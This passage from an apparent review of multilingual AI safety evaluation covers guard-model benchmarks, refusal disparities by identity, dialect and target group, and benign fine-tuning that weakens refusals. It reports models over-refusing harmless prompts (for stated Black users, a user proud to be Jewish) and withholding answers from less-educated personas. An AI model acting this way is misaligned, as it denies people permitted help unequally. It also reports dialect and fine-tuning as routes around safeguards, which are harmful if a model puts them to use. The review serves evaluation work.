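| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.2 | 85.3 | 85.8 | 87.7 | 84.1 | 90.6 | 82.1 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 88.9 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 82.7 | 89.9 | 79.5 |
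| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | 87.2 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 85.6 | 78.3 | 80.2 | 74.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 76.8 | 64.1 | 68.5 | 54.9 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 46.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta) | 74.4 | 58.2 | 62.4 | 43.0 | 44.4 | 38.6 | 44.3 |

Every guard model scores highest in English on PolyGuardPrompts. The average across languages is only 2 to 4 points below the English score for the newer multilingual models, but 8 and 12 points below it for the two Llama Guards. However, none of the benchmark's 17 languages is low-resource. Shin and Hwang found that Qwen3Guard is less accurate at judging answers in Swahili, which suggests that the gaps would be wider if the benchmark included low-resource languages.

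On RTP-LX, which languages score highest depends on the guard model and its setting. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard scores higher in Russian and Arabic than in English. In loose mode, its English score is 10 points lower and its Arabic score 46 points lower, which puts Arabic far below English. The model apparently labels a lot of toxic Arabic text "controversial" when it would label similar English text unsafe. An operator who tested both modes only in English would greatly underestimate how much the choice between them matters.

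### Who ran the tests

Most of these figures come from companies testing their own products against competitors. The YuFeng-XGuard team reported that Qwen3Guard's strict mode beat YuFeng-XGuard on multilingual prompts, but both are Alibaba products. GPT-OSS-Safeguard needs a written policy to work from, and the team gave it the labelling rules used for YuFeng-XGuard's training data. It might score differently with another policy.

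PolyGuard has an advantage on PolyGuardPrompts because its training data come from the same English collection as the test. *CultureGuard*, an NVIDIA paper by Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), reports that PolyGuard beat NVIDIA's new model on PolyGuardPrompts by 84.7 to 79.3 but scored slightly lower on average over eight tests (83.1 to 84.2). It also found both Llama Guards far behind, at 63.9 and 57.8. Alibaba's two teams rank them low as well, so this result doesn't depend on one competitor's tests.

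Small differences between languages are less reliable. In the Qwen Team's run of RTP-LX, Qwen3Guard's strict mode scored 92.1 in English, its highest score in any language. That was six points higher than in the YuFeng-XGuard team's run, while the Russian and Arabic scores hardly changed. PolyGuard's English score also differed between the runs (91.2 and 87.5), so the teams probably prepared the English data differently. Only the YuFeng-XGuard team's run shows Qwen3Guard working better in Russian than in English. Both teams found that Llama Guard 4 scored lower in English than in Arabic and Japanese, so it is a safer example of a guard model that does worse in English.

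The labels also limit what such scores can show. Kumar and colleagues reused the labels from the English originals and had three people check 50 items in each language. The majority's labels for the English text and its translation agreed almost perfectly, but the annotators agreed only moderately with one another about what was harmful (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A gap of two or three points between languages may mean little when people disagree that much.

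*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Llama Guard 3 on prompts asking for articles that present false claims as true. The prompts used names from 195 countries, and there were more than 80,000 in each of eight languages. Llama Guard 3 flagged 50.3% of the prompts in Urdu, 46.7% in Arabic, 42.6% in English, 37.8% in French and 9.1% in Igbo. Official language support was a poor guide to these rates, since Meta lists French as supported but not Urdu or Arabic.

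The rates are low overall partly because Llama Guard's policy has no category for a false claim about job figures. That can't explain the low rate in Igbo, because the claims were the same in every language. The high rate in Urdu is harder to interpret because a guard model that flagged Urdu more often regardless of content would get the same result, and Khan and colleagues used no harmless prompts to check for this.

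### What an F1 score hides

Consider an invented guard model that screens 100,000 prompts in each of two languages, of which 1% are harmful.

| Language | Recall | False alarms | Harmful prompts blocked (of 1,000) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 99,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 |
| Swahili | 70% | 15% | 700 | 14,850 |

The guard model protects Swahili speakers less than English speakers and blocks three times as many of their harmless requests. Even in English, more than five in six blocked prompts are harmless, because harmless prompts are much more common than harmful ones. On a test set that was half harmful, the same model would have an F1 of 92% in English and 76% in Swahili, but neither score indicates how often it would interrupt ordinary users.

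Two guard models can even have the same F1 and treat users very differently. If half the test prompts are harmful, recall is $r$ and the false alarm rate is $f$, the formula becomes

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r+f}$$

The tables by language in both Alibaba reports give only F1, so a score of 85% in Arabic could come from a filter that catches 75% of harmful prompts with 1.5% false alarms, or from one that catches 95% with 28.5% false alarms. On the 100,000 prompts above, the second filter would block 200 more harmful prompts than the first and almost 27,000 more harmless ones.

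The share of harmful texts in the test also affects the F1 score. A guard model that flags everything has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of texts that are harmful. If that share were 80%, its F1 would be 89%, higher than most of the RTP-LX scores in the table. Developers should therefore report recall and false alarm rates separately for each language. Operators can then use these rates to estimate how the model would perform on their own traffic, where the share of harmful prompts is usually much smaller than in a test.

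### One threshold or one for each language

YuFeng-XGuard used the same thresholds in every language. This is simple, but it produces unequal results if scores are lower in some languages than in others.

Separate thresholds for each language would help with only some kinds of error. Lowering a threshold catches more harmful prompts but also flags more harmless ones. If a guard model misses many harmful prompts in a language but flags few harmless ones, its threshold there is probably too high, and lowering it may be enough. Qwen3Guard's loose mode may have this problem in Arabic, since counting "controversial" texts as unsafe more than doubled its F1. In the invented Swahili example, the guard model misses more harmful prompts and flags more harmless ones than in English, so no threshold can fix both. It is worse at telling the two apart in Swahili and needs better training.

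The operator also has to decide whether to equalize recall or false alarm rates across languages. Raising recall in Swahili to the English level of 90% would push the false alarm rate above 15%, while cutting false alarms to 5% would let even more harmful prompts through. A company worried about weapons instructions might choose equal recall. Equal false alarm rates may be better for a homework helper, which gets few dangerous requests.

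Setting thresholds properly takes a lot of labelled data. To measure a recall of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, an operator needs roughly 140 harmful prompts in the language. Measuring a false alarm rate of about 5% to within 1 point takes about 1,800 harmless prompts. Harmless prompts are easy to find, but if only 1% of traffic is harmful, people would have to label about 14,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 140 harmful ones. Translating harmful prompts from English takes less work, but introduces the translation errors that affect other safety tests.

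Much smaller samples can still help. Aziz and colleagues' internal repair used 64 examples per language, which helped on average. But only 32 of the 64 were harmless, so a single error changed the measured false alarm rate by three points.

An operator with no labelled data can at least limit false alarms by setting each language's threshold so that the guard model flags 5% of ordinary traffic. If 1% of that traffic is harmful, the false alarm rate must be between about 4% and 5%, however many harmful prompts the guard model catches. This method doesn't measure recall, and it becomes unreliable in a language with many more harmful requests than expected.

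### Translating the text first

An operator can translate every text into English and use an English classifier instead of training a guard model in many languages. In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built such a system for 132 languages. One part identifies the language, another translates the text and a third classifies the translation.

To test it, they translated 500 English texts into all 132 languages. The system classified 97.2% of the English texts correctly, but only 70.4% across all the languages. They traced low scores in several languages to translation failures. In one case, a user wrote in Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, about a plan to burn down a local government office. The translation instead mentioned the Gaza Strip and moving an office. The classifier still correctly labelled it unsafe because the translation also mentioned damage to a building's foundations,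 but an operator can't rely on a bad translation to keep such a detail.

Upadhayay and Behzadan also compared their system with Llama Guard 3, which classified the same texts directly. The table gives the share of correct labels and, in brackets, the difference from English in percentage points.

| Language | X-Guard, translating first | Llama Guard 3 8B, direct |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 92.4% |
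| Hindi | 85.0% (−12.2) | 72.8% (−19.6) |
| German | 82.8% (−14.4) | 79.0% (−13.4) |
| Portuguese | 81.6% (−15.6) | 80.2% (−12.2) |
| Thai | 81.0% (−16.2) | 75.0% (−17.4) |
| Italian | 73.1% (−24.1) | 80.4% (−12.0) |
| Spanish | 70.8% (−26.4) | 80.6% (−11.8) |
| French | 70.4% (−26.8) | 87.2% (−5.2) |

X-Guard was more accurate than Llama Guard in four of the seven languages other than English, but it was also more accurate in English, where it translated nothing. Each filter's drop in accuracy from English is therefore a fairer comparison. X-Guard's drop was clearly smaller than Llama Guard's only in Hindi, and it was at least twice as large in Italian, Spanish and French.

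Good translation software exists for French and Spanish, so these losses probably come from X-Guard's translator. It started with about 50 languages, and Upadhayay and Behzadan suspect that extending it to 132 made it worse. A better translator might improve the results a lot. But the test may also overstate how well this approach works, because the foreign texts were translated from English and are probably easier to translate back than what people write in their own slang. To settle the question, someone would have to run the same classifier on native texts and on their translations.

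For now, translating text before classifying it seems most useful as a fallback where direct classification is weak and the translator is good. Language models sometimes refuse to translate harmful text, which is partly why Joshi and colleagues used Google Translate to prepare their training data. The same refusals would leave a filter without a translation to classify.

### Filters built for local use

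Translated safety data lacks any harms that were missing from the English original, so several teams have built tools for particular regions. For example, LionGuard 2 is a filter for Singapore, SEA-SafeguardBench tests guard models for Southeast Asia, and UbuntuGuard tests them on African languages.

CultureGuard, an NVIDIA project, tries to adapt English data to other cultures automatically. One language model picks out the examples tied to a culture, about a quarter of the total, and another rewrites them for each target culture. For instance, a question about using a fake Social Security card to get a job becomes one about using a fake Aadhaar card, the Indian identity document, to get a SIM card. The team then translates the text into the target language and back into English, and keeps it only if an English guard model gives the original and the back-translation the same safety label.

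Most of the benefit came from training on data in other languages, and cultural adaptation added little. NVIDIA's earlier guard model, built on the same base model but trained on English data, had an average F1 of 64.2 over eight tests. A guard model trained on plain translations scored 81.7, and adding the culturally adapted examples raised that to 82.8.

Local knowledge may still be important. Most of the tests contain many translated prompts, which give a guard model little chance to use it. Local people didn't write the adapted examples, and Joshi and colleagues found that some adaptations were superficial or left the text unchanged. But even on their test, which includes adapted prompts, the gain was only 0.7 points for prompts and 0.1 for answers.

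### Asylum questions in English and Farsi

For *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a test published by Mozilla.ai, Pakzad and Nissani wrote 30 scenarios based on questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask a chatbot, and translated them into Farsi. Judging the chatbot's answers can require local knowledge. For example, advice to contact one's embassy looks harmless under a general safety policy, but it can expose someone fleeing their own government to arrest. They therefore wrote a policy for asylum cases, in both English and Farsi.

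Three chatbots answered the questions, and three guard models scored each answer once against each version of the policy. Since the two versions mean the same thing, the scores should have matched. Glider, which scores answers from 0 to 4, gave 78 of the 180 answers scores that differed by at least two points. GPT-5-nano, which only passes or fails an answer, gave different results for about 15%. FlowJudge, which scores from 1 to 5, gave scores at least two points apart for only three answers.

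Some of these changes may be random, because a guard model can score the same text differently each time it runs. Pakzad and Nissani ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so they couldn't measure this variation. But Glider gave lower average scores with the Farsi policy in five of six comparisons, which suggests that the policy's language had some effect.

FlowJudge, the more consistent guard model, wasn't more accurate. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi, rated the chatbots' answers by hand and gave Mistral Small an average of 4.10 out of 5 in English and 3.55 in Farsi. FlowJudge, using the English policy, gave it 4.20 in English and 4.65 in Farsi. An operator relying on FlowJudge would have thought the Farsi answers were better. The human ratings come from one person and cover 30 answers per language, but they show why someone who reads the language should check a filter before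 an operator trusts it.

The results don't settle which language to write a policy in. Glider and FlowJudge each came closer to the human ratings with the English policy in five of six comparisons. GPT-5-nano, however, was stricter than the human rater with both versions. It failed 29 of the 180 answers under the English policy and 20 under the Farsi policy, while the human rater failed seven.

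## Are different groups of users refused and protected alike?

Two people who write in the same language may still get different treatment from a model. Studies of these differences use "group" to mean who the user claims to be ("I'm a Black man"), how the user writes (in a dialect or in halting English, for instance), or whom the request is about (a request for jokes about Mexicans). A single prompt can involve all three, and a result for one may not hold for the others. For example, a model that protects Muslims by readily refusing to insult them may still refuse harmless requests from Muslim users more often than those from other users.

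### What a stated identity can show

The usual experiment sends a model the same prompts several times and changes only the user's stated identity. Since every identity comes with the same prompts, any difference beyond chance must come from the statement, as in a randomised trial. But this is the effect of a signal, which differs from how the model serves real members of the group. They ask different questions, write in their own ways and usually don't announce who they are. The refusal rate that group $g$ actually meets is

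$$r_g = \sum_{s,x} P(s,x\mid g)\; r(s,x)$$

where $r(s,x)$ is the chance that the model refuses prompt $x$ when it comes with signal $s$, and $P(s,x\mid g)$ is the share of the group's requests that combine the two. The experiment shows how $r(s,x)$ changes with $s$ for a fixed set of prompts, but it reveals nothing about the shares. If stating an identity raises refusals by 8 percentage points but only 2% of the group's requests include the statement, it adds just 0.16 points to the group's overall rate.

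Models can also misrepresent the people a label describes. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026) had five models fill in a questionnaire on abortion stigma for 627 invented personas, matched to the demographics of a real sample of US clinic patients. Four of the models gave Black personas higher scores than White ones for worry about other people's judgment, whereas White patients scored higher in the real sample.

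### One word in the user's profile

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested the effects of stated identity and dialect on about 2,200 harmless prompts on politics, religion, race and gender. Each prompt was the opening of a Wikipedia sentence, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and the model had to respond in one sentence. Some versions stated that the user was a White, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive and needed help. Other versions stated no identity but put the instruction in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. The table gives the results for Google's Gemma-3-12B. The other model tested, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused.

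| Signal | Refusal rate | Outright refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Stated: Black | 28.9% | 7 |
| Stated: White | 20.7% | 15 |
| Stated: Singaporean | 18.8% | 6 |
| AAVE instruction | 5.4% | 3 |
| Singlish instruction | 0.8% | 2 |
| Standard English, no identity | 4.5% | 5 |

The Black and White profiles differ by a single word, so the 8.3-point gap between them is good evidence that Gemma reacts to stated race. The larger gap between any profile and the plain instruction is harder to interpret, because the profiles also add a sex, a job and an appeal for help.

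The gap's connection to safety training is less clear. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals in the table were outright. In the rest, Gemma mostly asked for the full prompt or for more context. Haq and Saldías count these as "soft refusals" because the user still gets no answer, and they argue that a genuine need for context would not vary with the user's race. Their argument shows that the stated race matters, but it is also natural in conversation to ask for the rest of an unfinished sentence. A personal profile may just make Gemma more conversational. For example, one of its answers to the Black profile ended by wishing the user luck with his sales work.

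### Counting only the prompts with mixed outcomes

Haq and Saldías repeated the comparison on the 706 prompts that Gemma refused under some of the six conditions but not others, to show that identity, and not the topic, triggers refusals. This makes the gap look about three times as large, because it leaves out prompts that Gemma always or never refused, which add to the total but not to the difference between profiles. Gemma refused 182 more prompts for the Black profile than for the White one, which is 8.3% of all 2,201 prompts but about 26% of the 706.

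The larger figure covers only prompts on which the outcome was known to vary. Nobody can pick these prompts out in advance, so the figure doesn't predict how often a new request will fail. Some prompts may also have mixed outcomes because of the other changes in wording or random variation in the model's answers. Running each profile twice would show how many prompts get different outcomes even when the identity stays the same.

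The restriction also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A standard test for two independent proportions gives a statistic of about 6.4 on the full set, while Haq and Saldías report 11.3 on the restricted set. But the two profiles' answers aren't independent, because they share the same prompts. McNemar's test is designed for such pairs and would be the one to report. The restriction wouldn't change its result, because it uses only prompts on which the two profiles had different outcomes.

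A similar difference appears in the study's regressions. Averaged over stated identities and dialects, the odds of refusal are 1.5 times as high for the Black conditions as for the White ones in a plain logistic regression, and 4.2 times as high in a regression that gives each prompt its own starting level. Both figures can be correct, because the second describes the shift for a single prompt, while the first averages over all prompts, most of which are so far from the borderline that a change of profile hardly affects them. Estimating how many more refusals to expect requires the difference in percentage points.

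### Dialect

Gemma refused far less often when prompts left out the user's stated identity, with or without dialect. Refusals fell from 28.9% with a stated Black identity to 5.4% with African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and from 20.7% with a stated White identity to 4.5% with a plain instruction in standard English. Haq and Saldías describe dialect as a way around Gemma's safety training, but the second comparison shows that most of the drop comes from leaving out the stated identity. Gemma refused slightly more often with AAVE than with the plain instruction, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

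Refusals were 3.7 points lower with the Singlish sentence than with the plain instruction. But the study used only one sentence per dialect, so the difference may come from that sentence's wording rather than from Singlish. The researchers drafted these sentences with a language model's help and checked them against descriptions of the dialects, and they kept the rest of each prompt in standard English. People who grew up speaking a dialect write with far more variety.

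The study also used a classifier to score how negatively each answer portrayed people, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers to AAVE prompts scored 0.006 more negative than answers to prompts in plain standard English, and answers to Singlish prompts scored 0.016 more negative. Haq and Saldías see a risk that dialect speakers receive less filtered and more hostile text. The differences are statistically clear but very small. Since none of the prompts was harmful, the results can't show whether using dialect helps anyone obtain dangerous material.

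Older research on filters found that dialect caused more blocking. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of the problem. Later work, reviewed by Haq and Saldías, found that classifiers disproportionately flagged African American English even when a text didn't mention race, and that grammar and word choice alone could change the classification. This doesn't contradict the Gemma results, because filters and chat models are separate systems, trained separately. In a product that combines them, the chat model could answer speakers of African American English as readily as anyone else while the filter blocked more of their messages. An operator could check for this by measuring the filter's false alarms for each dialect, as for each language.

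Dialect may also affect safety training. Preference training often relies on a reward model, a program that scores candidate answers. According to a 2025 study that Haq and Saldías cite, reward models often score text in African American English lower and are about 4% less accurate on it. A model trained on these scores could learn to treat the dialect differently.

### Requests about a group

When researchers compare refusal rates by the group that a request mentions, the prompts about each group are usually different. A group that appears in more toxic prompts will have a higher refusal rate even if the model treats every group alike. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, adjust for this in an audit of 21 open models. They calculate the refusal rate that each group would have if its prompts had the same mix as the whole test:

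$$r_g^{\text{adj}} = \sum_{t} r_{g,t}\,P(t) \qquad\qquad \Delta_g = r_g - r_g^{\text{adj}}$$

Here $t$ is the prompt type (toxic or harmless), $r_{g,t}$ is the refusal rate for prompts of type $t$ about group $g$, and $P(t)$ is the share of all prompts in the test that are of type $t$. The table gives an invented example in which half of all prompts are toxic.

| Group | Share of toxic prompts | Toxic prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Raw rate | Adjusted rate | $\Delta$ in points |
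|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 5% | 49% | 32.5% | +16.5 |
| B | 20% | 60% | 5% | 16% | 32.5% | −16.5 |
| C | 20% | 60% | 20% | 28% | 40% | −12 |

The model treats groups A and B identically, but A's raw refusal rate is three times B's because A's prompts are more toxic. The model treats group C differently, refusing four times as many of its harmless prompts, yet C's raw rate is far below A's. Only the adjusted rates show which groups the model treats differently.

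$\Delta$ measures the part of the raw rate that comes from the mix of prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a positive $\Delta$ as over-protection when they present their results by group, but that reading doesn't fit their formula. In the example, C is the only group whose harmless prompts get extra refusals, and its $\Delta$ is negative.

In practice, the adjustment changed little. The largest $\Delta$ in the results by group was 1.16 points, for Llama-3-8B on prompts about physical disability. Most of the audit's evidence on groups comes from ToxiGen, a set of about 251,000 machine-written statements about 13 groups, almost exactly half of them toxic. The method can only correct for differences it includes, so if the toxic prompts about one group are more extreme than those about another, splitting prompts into toxic and harmless won't remove that difference.

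Even an adjusted refusal rate combines justified refusals with over-refusals, so separate rates for each are more informative. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts. In another example from the audit, Llama-3-8B refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, so protecting the group as a target led to worse service for one of its members.

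The audit's other main claim, that models protect people with disabilities less well than racial and religious groups, has weaker support. It clearly holds for only one model, Airavata, which was built for India. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability and to between 2.6% and 5.7% of those about other groups. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate of unsafe answers on prompts about mental disability, at 0.05%, and its highest on prompts about Jewish people, at 0.59%.

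Most of these rates are too low to rank the groups reliably. Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate ranged from 0.04% for prompts about Muslims to 0.20% for those about women, or roughly 4 and 19 unsafe answers. A second judge put the model's overall rate at 1.12% instead of 0.11%, a bigger difference than any between its groups. With 13 groups and 21 models, some group will also stand out by chance. The judges agreed much more closely on over-refusal, at 8.6% and 8.7% for the same model, so the findings on harmless prompts are more reliable.

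### The same harmful request with different targets

Researchers can also keep the mix of prompts the same for every group instead of adjusting for it afterwards. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) took 800 harmful requests, replaced the target in each with a blank, and filled the blank with each of 41 groups. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B.

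Among religious groups, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all refused requests targeting Jews or Muslims most often and requests targeting Taoists least often. Mexicans were among the three most protected nationalities in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least protected. Gemini and Llama refused more requests targeting transgender people than men or women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. When a request combined a nationality or religion with a transgender identity, the refusal rate was often much higher than for the nationality or religion alone.

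Whether this is a flaw depends on what refusals are for. Khorramrouz and Levy argue that a guardrail should respond to the content and intent of a request, and that a demand for insults is the same demand whoever the target is. But Al Hasan and Biswas note, when discussing the limits of their audit, that identical words can do more harm to a group with a history of persecution. A request for a joke about the French may therefore deserve a different answer from a request for the same joke about a persecuted minority. The experiment can't settle this because it didn't measure how harmful each answer was. But a group's history does little to justify different answers when a model should refuse the request for any target, such as a request for an essay on why a nationality doesn't deserve healthcare.

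The figures for full refusals are reliable, since the automatic labels closely matched human ones (F1 of 98%). The automatic labels were much less accurate at distinguishing full compliance from compliance with a disclaimer (F1 of about 55%), so differences in how fully the models complied are less certain.

### Answering as a national, or about one

A user can also ask a model to take on a group's identity. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys, covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. A persona prompt told the model to imagine being, say, an Egyptian, while an observer prompt asked how an average Egyptian would respond. They used both prompts in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish, depending on the country. The user doesn't claim to belong to the group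 in either prompt.

Zahraei and colleagues report that switching from English to the local language lowered refusals with persona prompts and raised them with observer prompts. But in their figures for the 29 most sensitive questions, on topics such as domestic violence and acceptance of gay people, the switch changed refusals in the same direction with both kinds of prompt, though by different amounts.

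| Prompt | Refused in English | Refused in the local language | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 24.1% | 16.2% | −7.9 |
| Observer | 17.6% | 16.4% | −1.2 |

The rise with observer prompts must therefore come from the less sensitive questions, which make up most of the set. On the sensitive questions, the choice of prompt made a clear difference in English but almost none in the local languages, an interaction of 6.7 points.

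The researchers suggest that models are poor at recognizing risk in other languages because safety data are mostly in English, but they didn't test this explanation. Accuracy also fell in the local languages, by 0.05 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the national survey average. The researchers say the cause could be weaker cultural understanding or weaker general ability in the language, and that they can't separate the two. The same doubt applies to refusals, because a model that follows a Persian instruction less well may also react less to the persona in it.

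The judge's mistakes add more uncertainty. Human annotators checked 500 responses that it had labelled refusals and found that 27% contained an answer. In some of these, the model dropped the persona, explained that it was an AI and then gave a number. That can happen only with a persona prompt, so the judge may have inflated the refusal rates for persona prompts in particular. The higher refusal rate on sensitive questions remained after a correction for such errors, but the correction wasn't applied to the comparison between persona and observer prompts.

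### Differences in level and effects of training

Nearly all of these results measure differences between groups in finished models, so they don't show that safety training caused those differences. This limitation applies to Gemma, which may have learned its reaction to the word "Black" from ordinary text, and to all the models in the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas.

Zahraei and colleagues compared checkpoints of Olmo-3-32B using persona prompts in English. The model refused 20.5% of sensitive questions as a base model, 9.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after preference training and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Some of the base model's refusals may be failures to follow the instruction. From supervised fine-tuning onwards, refusals rose more on sensitive questions than on harmless ones, so the effect of training depended on the topic. These stages also teach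 general skills, so the rise isn't the effect of safety data alone.

For countries, however, the study reports only levels of refusal. Models refused questions about Palestine most often, at 35.2%, even though the answers they did give were the closest to survey results.

The other comparison with and without an intervention involves Gemini's adjustable safety filter. Khorramrouz and Levy ran their requests once with the filter off and once with it set to block only content with a high probability of harm. The overall shares of refusals and compliant answers hardly changed, but the chi-square statistic, which measures how much responses differ between groups, roughly doubled for all four attributes. It rose from 293 to 622 for gender and from 317 to 701 for religion. If both runs include the same number of answers, the filter made treatment less equal, an interaction that the overall shares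 would hide. However, a single run per setting is weak evidence, and the way blocked answers were counted could also have produced the increase.

### When the right answer depends on the user

Equal treatment is the wrong goal when the same answer helps one person and endangers another, as can happen with advice on whether to tell a partner about an abortion. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, models defaulted to secrecy for almost every persona. Five reproductive health experts who reviewed the results said that good advice depends on the safety of the relationship, the legal risks and whom the person can trust. Telling a partner may bring support, or violence if the partner is abusive. Similarly, advice to contact an embassy is harmless for a tourist but can be dangerous for an asylum seeker.

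Tests that label each prompt as harmful or harmless can't score cases where the right response depends on who is asking. Suppose 1,000 people ask how much of a common medicine is too much, of whom 950 are carers checking a dose and 50 are in crisis and need support first. A model that always answers would fail the 50 people in crisis, and one that always refuses would fail the 950 carers. A model that recognises 80% of the people in crisis, and mistakes 5% of the carers for them, would fail 10 people in crisis and about 48 carers. Its refusal rate should differ sharply between the two groups, so the figures to compare are the failure rates, which are 20% for people in crisis and 5% for carers. The operator has to decide how many failures among carers are worth accepting to prevent one among people in crisis.

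Age raises the same issue, and children may also leave out their age or lie about it. An experiment that adds "I'm 13" to a prompt would measure how a model responds to that statement, but not how well it protects children who never make it. The refusal experiments by Haq and Saldías can't show how models treat children, because every stated profile was an adult man with the same job. Khorramrouz and Levy varied only the target of the request, not the user.

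Signs of vulnerability can also make a model less helpful. Haq and Saldías describe an earlier experiment by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, all of which are now old. When a short biography presented the user as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States, the models gave fewer correct answers, withheld information more often and were more likely to sound condescending. The questions covered science and common misconceptions, so there was no safety reason to answer these users differently.

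Sharma and colleagues recommend that a model respond to demographic details by asking about safety and support before it gives advice. That could reduce both kinds of failure in the medicine example, but a refusal test would then have to distinguish useful questions from evasive ones. Under the scoring rules that Haq and Saldías applied to their unfinished sentences, asking whether it was safe to tell a partner would have been counted as a refusal.

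## Do safeguards hold up when the model is fine-tuned or deployed in another setting?

Developers mostly test safety training on the version of the model they release, with one request and one written answer per test. Customers then fine-tune the model on company data, write a new system prompt, connect the model to other software or have several copies work together. Each change can weaken a safeguard. Fine-tuning changes how the model computes its answers, including its refusals. A system prompt that tells the model to finish tasks may conflict with its training to refuse. Over a long conversation, a harmful goal can emerge from messages that each look harmless. A model with tools can cause harm through an action such as a bank transfer, without writing anything unsafe. When several copies work together, each one also responds to what the others write.

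### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Shin and Hwang found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary Korean instruction data made it less safe in Korean. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) varied the language of such data but kept the content the same. They had a language model write 1,000 English prompts with answers and checked by hand that none touched on safety. They then translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

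The team fine-tuned two small models from each of three families (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3) on one language at a time. They used LoRA, a common method that needs little compute because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Six models, nine languages, three random seeds and two training lengths gave 324 fine-tuned models. The six originals and 27 models trained at a gentler setting bring the total to 357.

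They measured safety with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful prompts, in English and in the fine-tuning language. Native speakers checked the translated prompts and rewrote the inaccurate ones. Software translated the answers back into English, and a judge model classified each answer by whether it complied with the harmful request. The table shows how often three of the models complied before and after one pass through the training data.

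| Model | Fine-tuning language | English prompts | Prompts in the fine-tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% to 65.5% | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% to 72.0% | 17.7% to 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% to 76.8% | 16.6% to 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% to 38.4% | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% to 49.5% | 13.2% to 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% to 50.5% | 23.0% to 13.7% |
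| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% to 69.8% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% to 72.5% | 65.7% to 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% to 36.5% | 42.3% to 4.8% |

Fine-tuning on the same harmless examples made Gemma comply with more harmful prompts and Qwen with fewer. In Llama, Hindi examples raised compliance in English and lowered it in Hindi, but with gentler training, compliance in Hindi rose slightly, to 25.3%. Gentler training on Hindi examples also raised Gemma's compliance with harmful English prompts much less, to 44.8% instead of 76.8%. Hawkins and colleagues used a strong training setting for their main runs, so many customers may see smaller changes.

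The models with 3 to 4 billion parameters changed less overall, but the results for one of them, Gemma-3-4B, depended on the language of the test. Fine-tuning it in English hardly affected its compliance with harmful English prompts. Fine-tuning it in other languages generally lowered its compliance with harmful English prompts but sharply raised its compliance with harmful prompts in the fine-tuning language. After Portuguese fine-tuning, the model complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before. A customer who tested this model only in English would probably have concluded that it was at least as safe as the original. The models usually complied less often outside English before fine-tuning, so the fourfold rise doesn't mean that Gemma became less safe in Portuguese than in English.

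Every fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with harmful English prompts more often, but only the English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish versions did so for prompts in their own language.

The customer wouldn't have noticed the increase in compliance with harmful prompts from a test of general ability either. As compliance rose, scores on a short version of the MMLU exam rose for Gemma-3-1B but fell for Llama-3.2-1B.

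The drop in Qwen3-0.6B probably doesn't mean the model became safer. After fine-tuning, it also complied with fewer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that it was losing its ability to give useful answers at all. When they trained models for five passes instead of one, compliance with harmful prompts often fell to zero, apparently for the same reason.

Translation errors make some of the results less certain. Native speakers rated 17% of the sampled Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in every other language. Translations of answers back into English were accurate for only 74% of Irish and Tagalog answers, but for 94% of Portuguese answers, so translation errors are unlikely to explain a fourfold rise.

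The models are also much smaller than most commercial ones. A limited check on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters used only English and Hindi data and the gentler setting. Llama again complied with harmful English prompts more often, and Qwen less often.

### The same request to a chatbot and to an agent

An agent is a model that can act through tools, such as programs that search files or send email. The operator gives the model a list of tools. To use one, the model replies with a structured command, called a tool call, which software then carries out.

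*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on the same harmful requests from AgentHarm, a safety test for agents, and changed only the instructions and tools around each request. The table shows how often the models refused.

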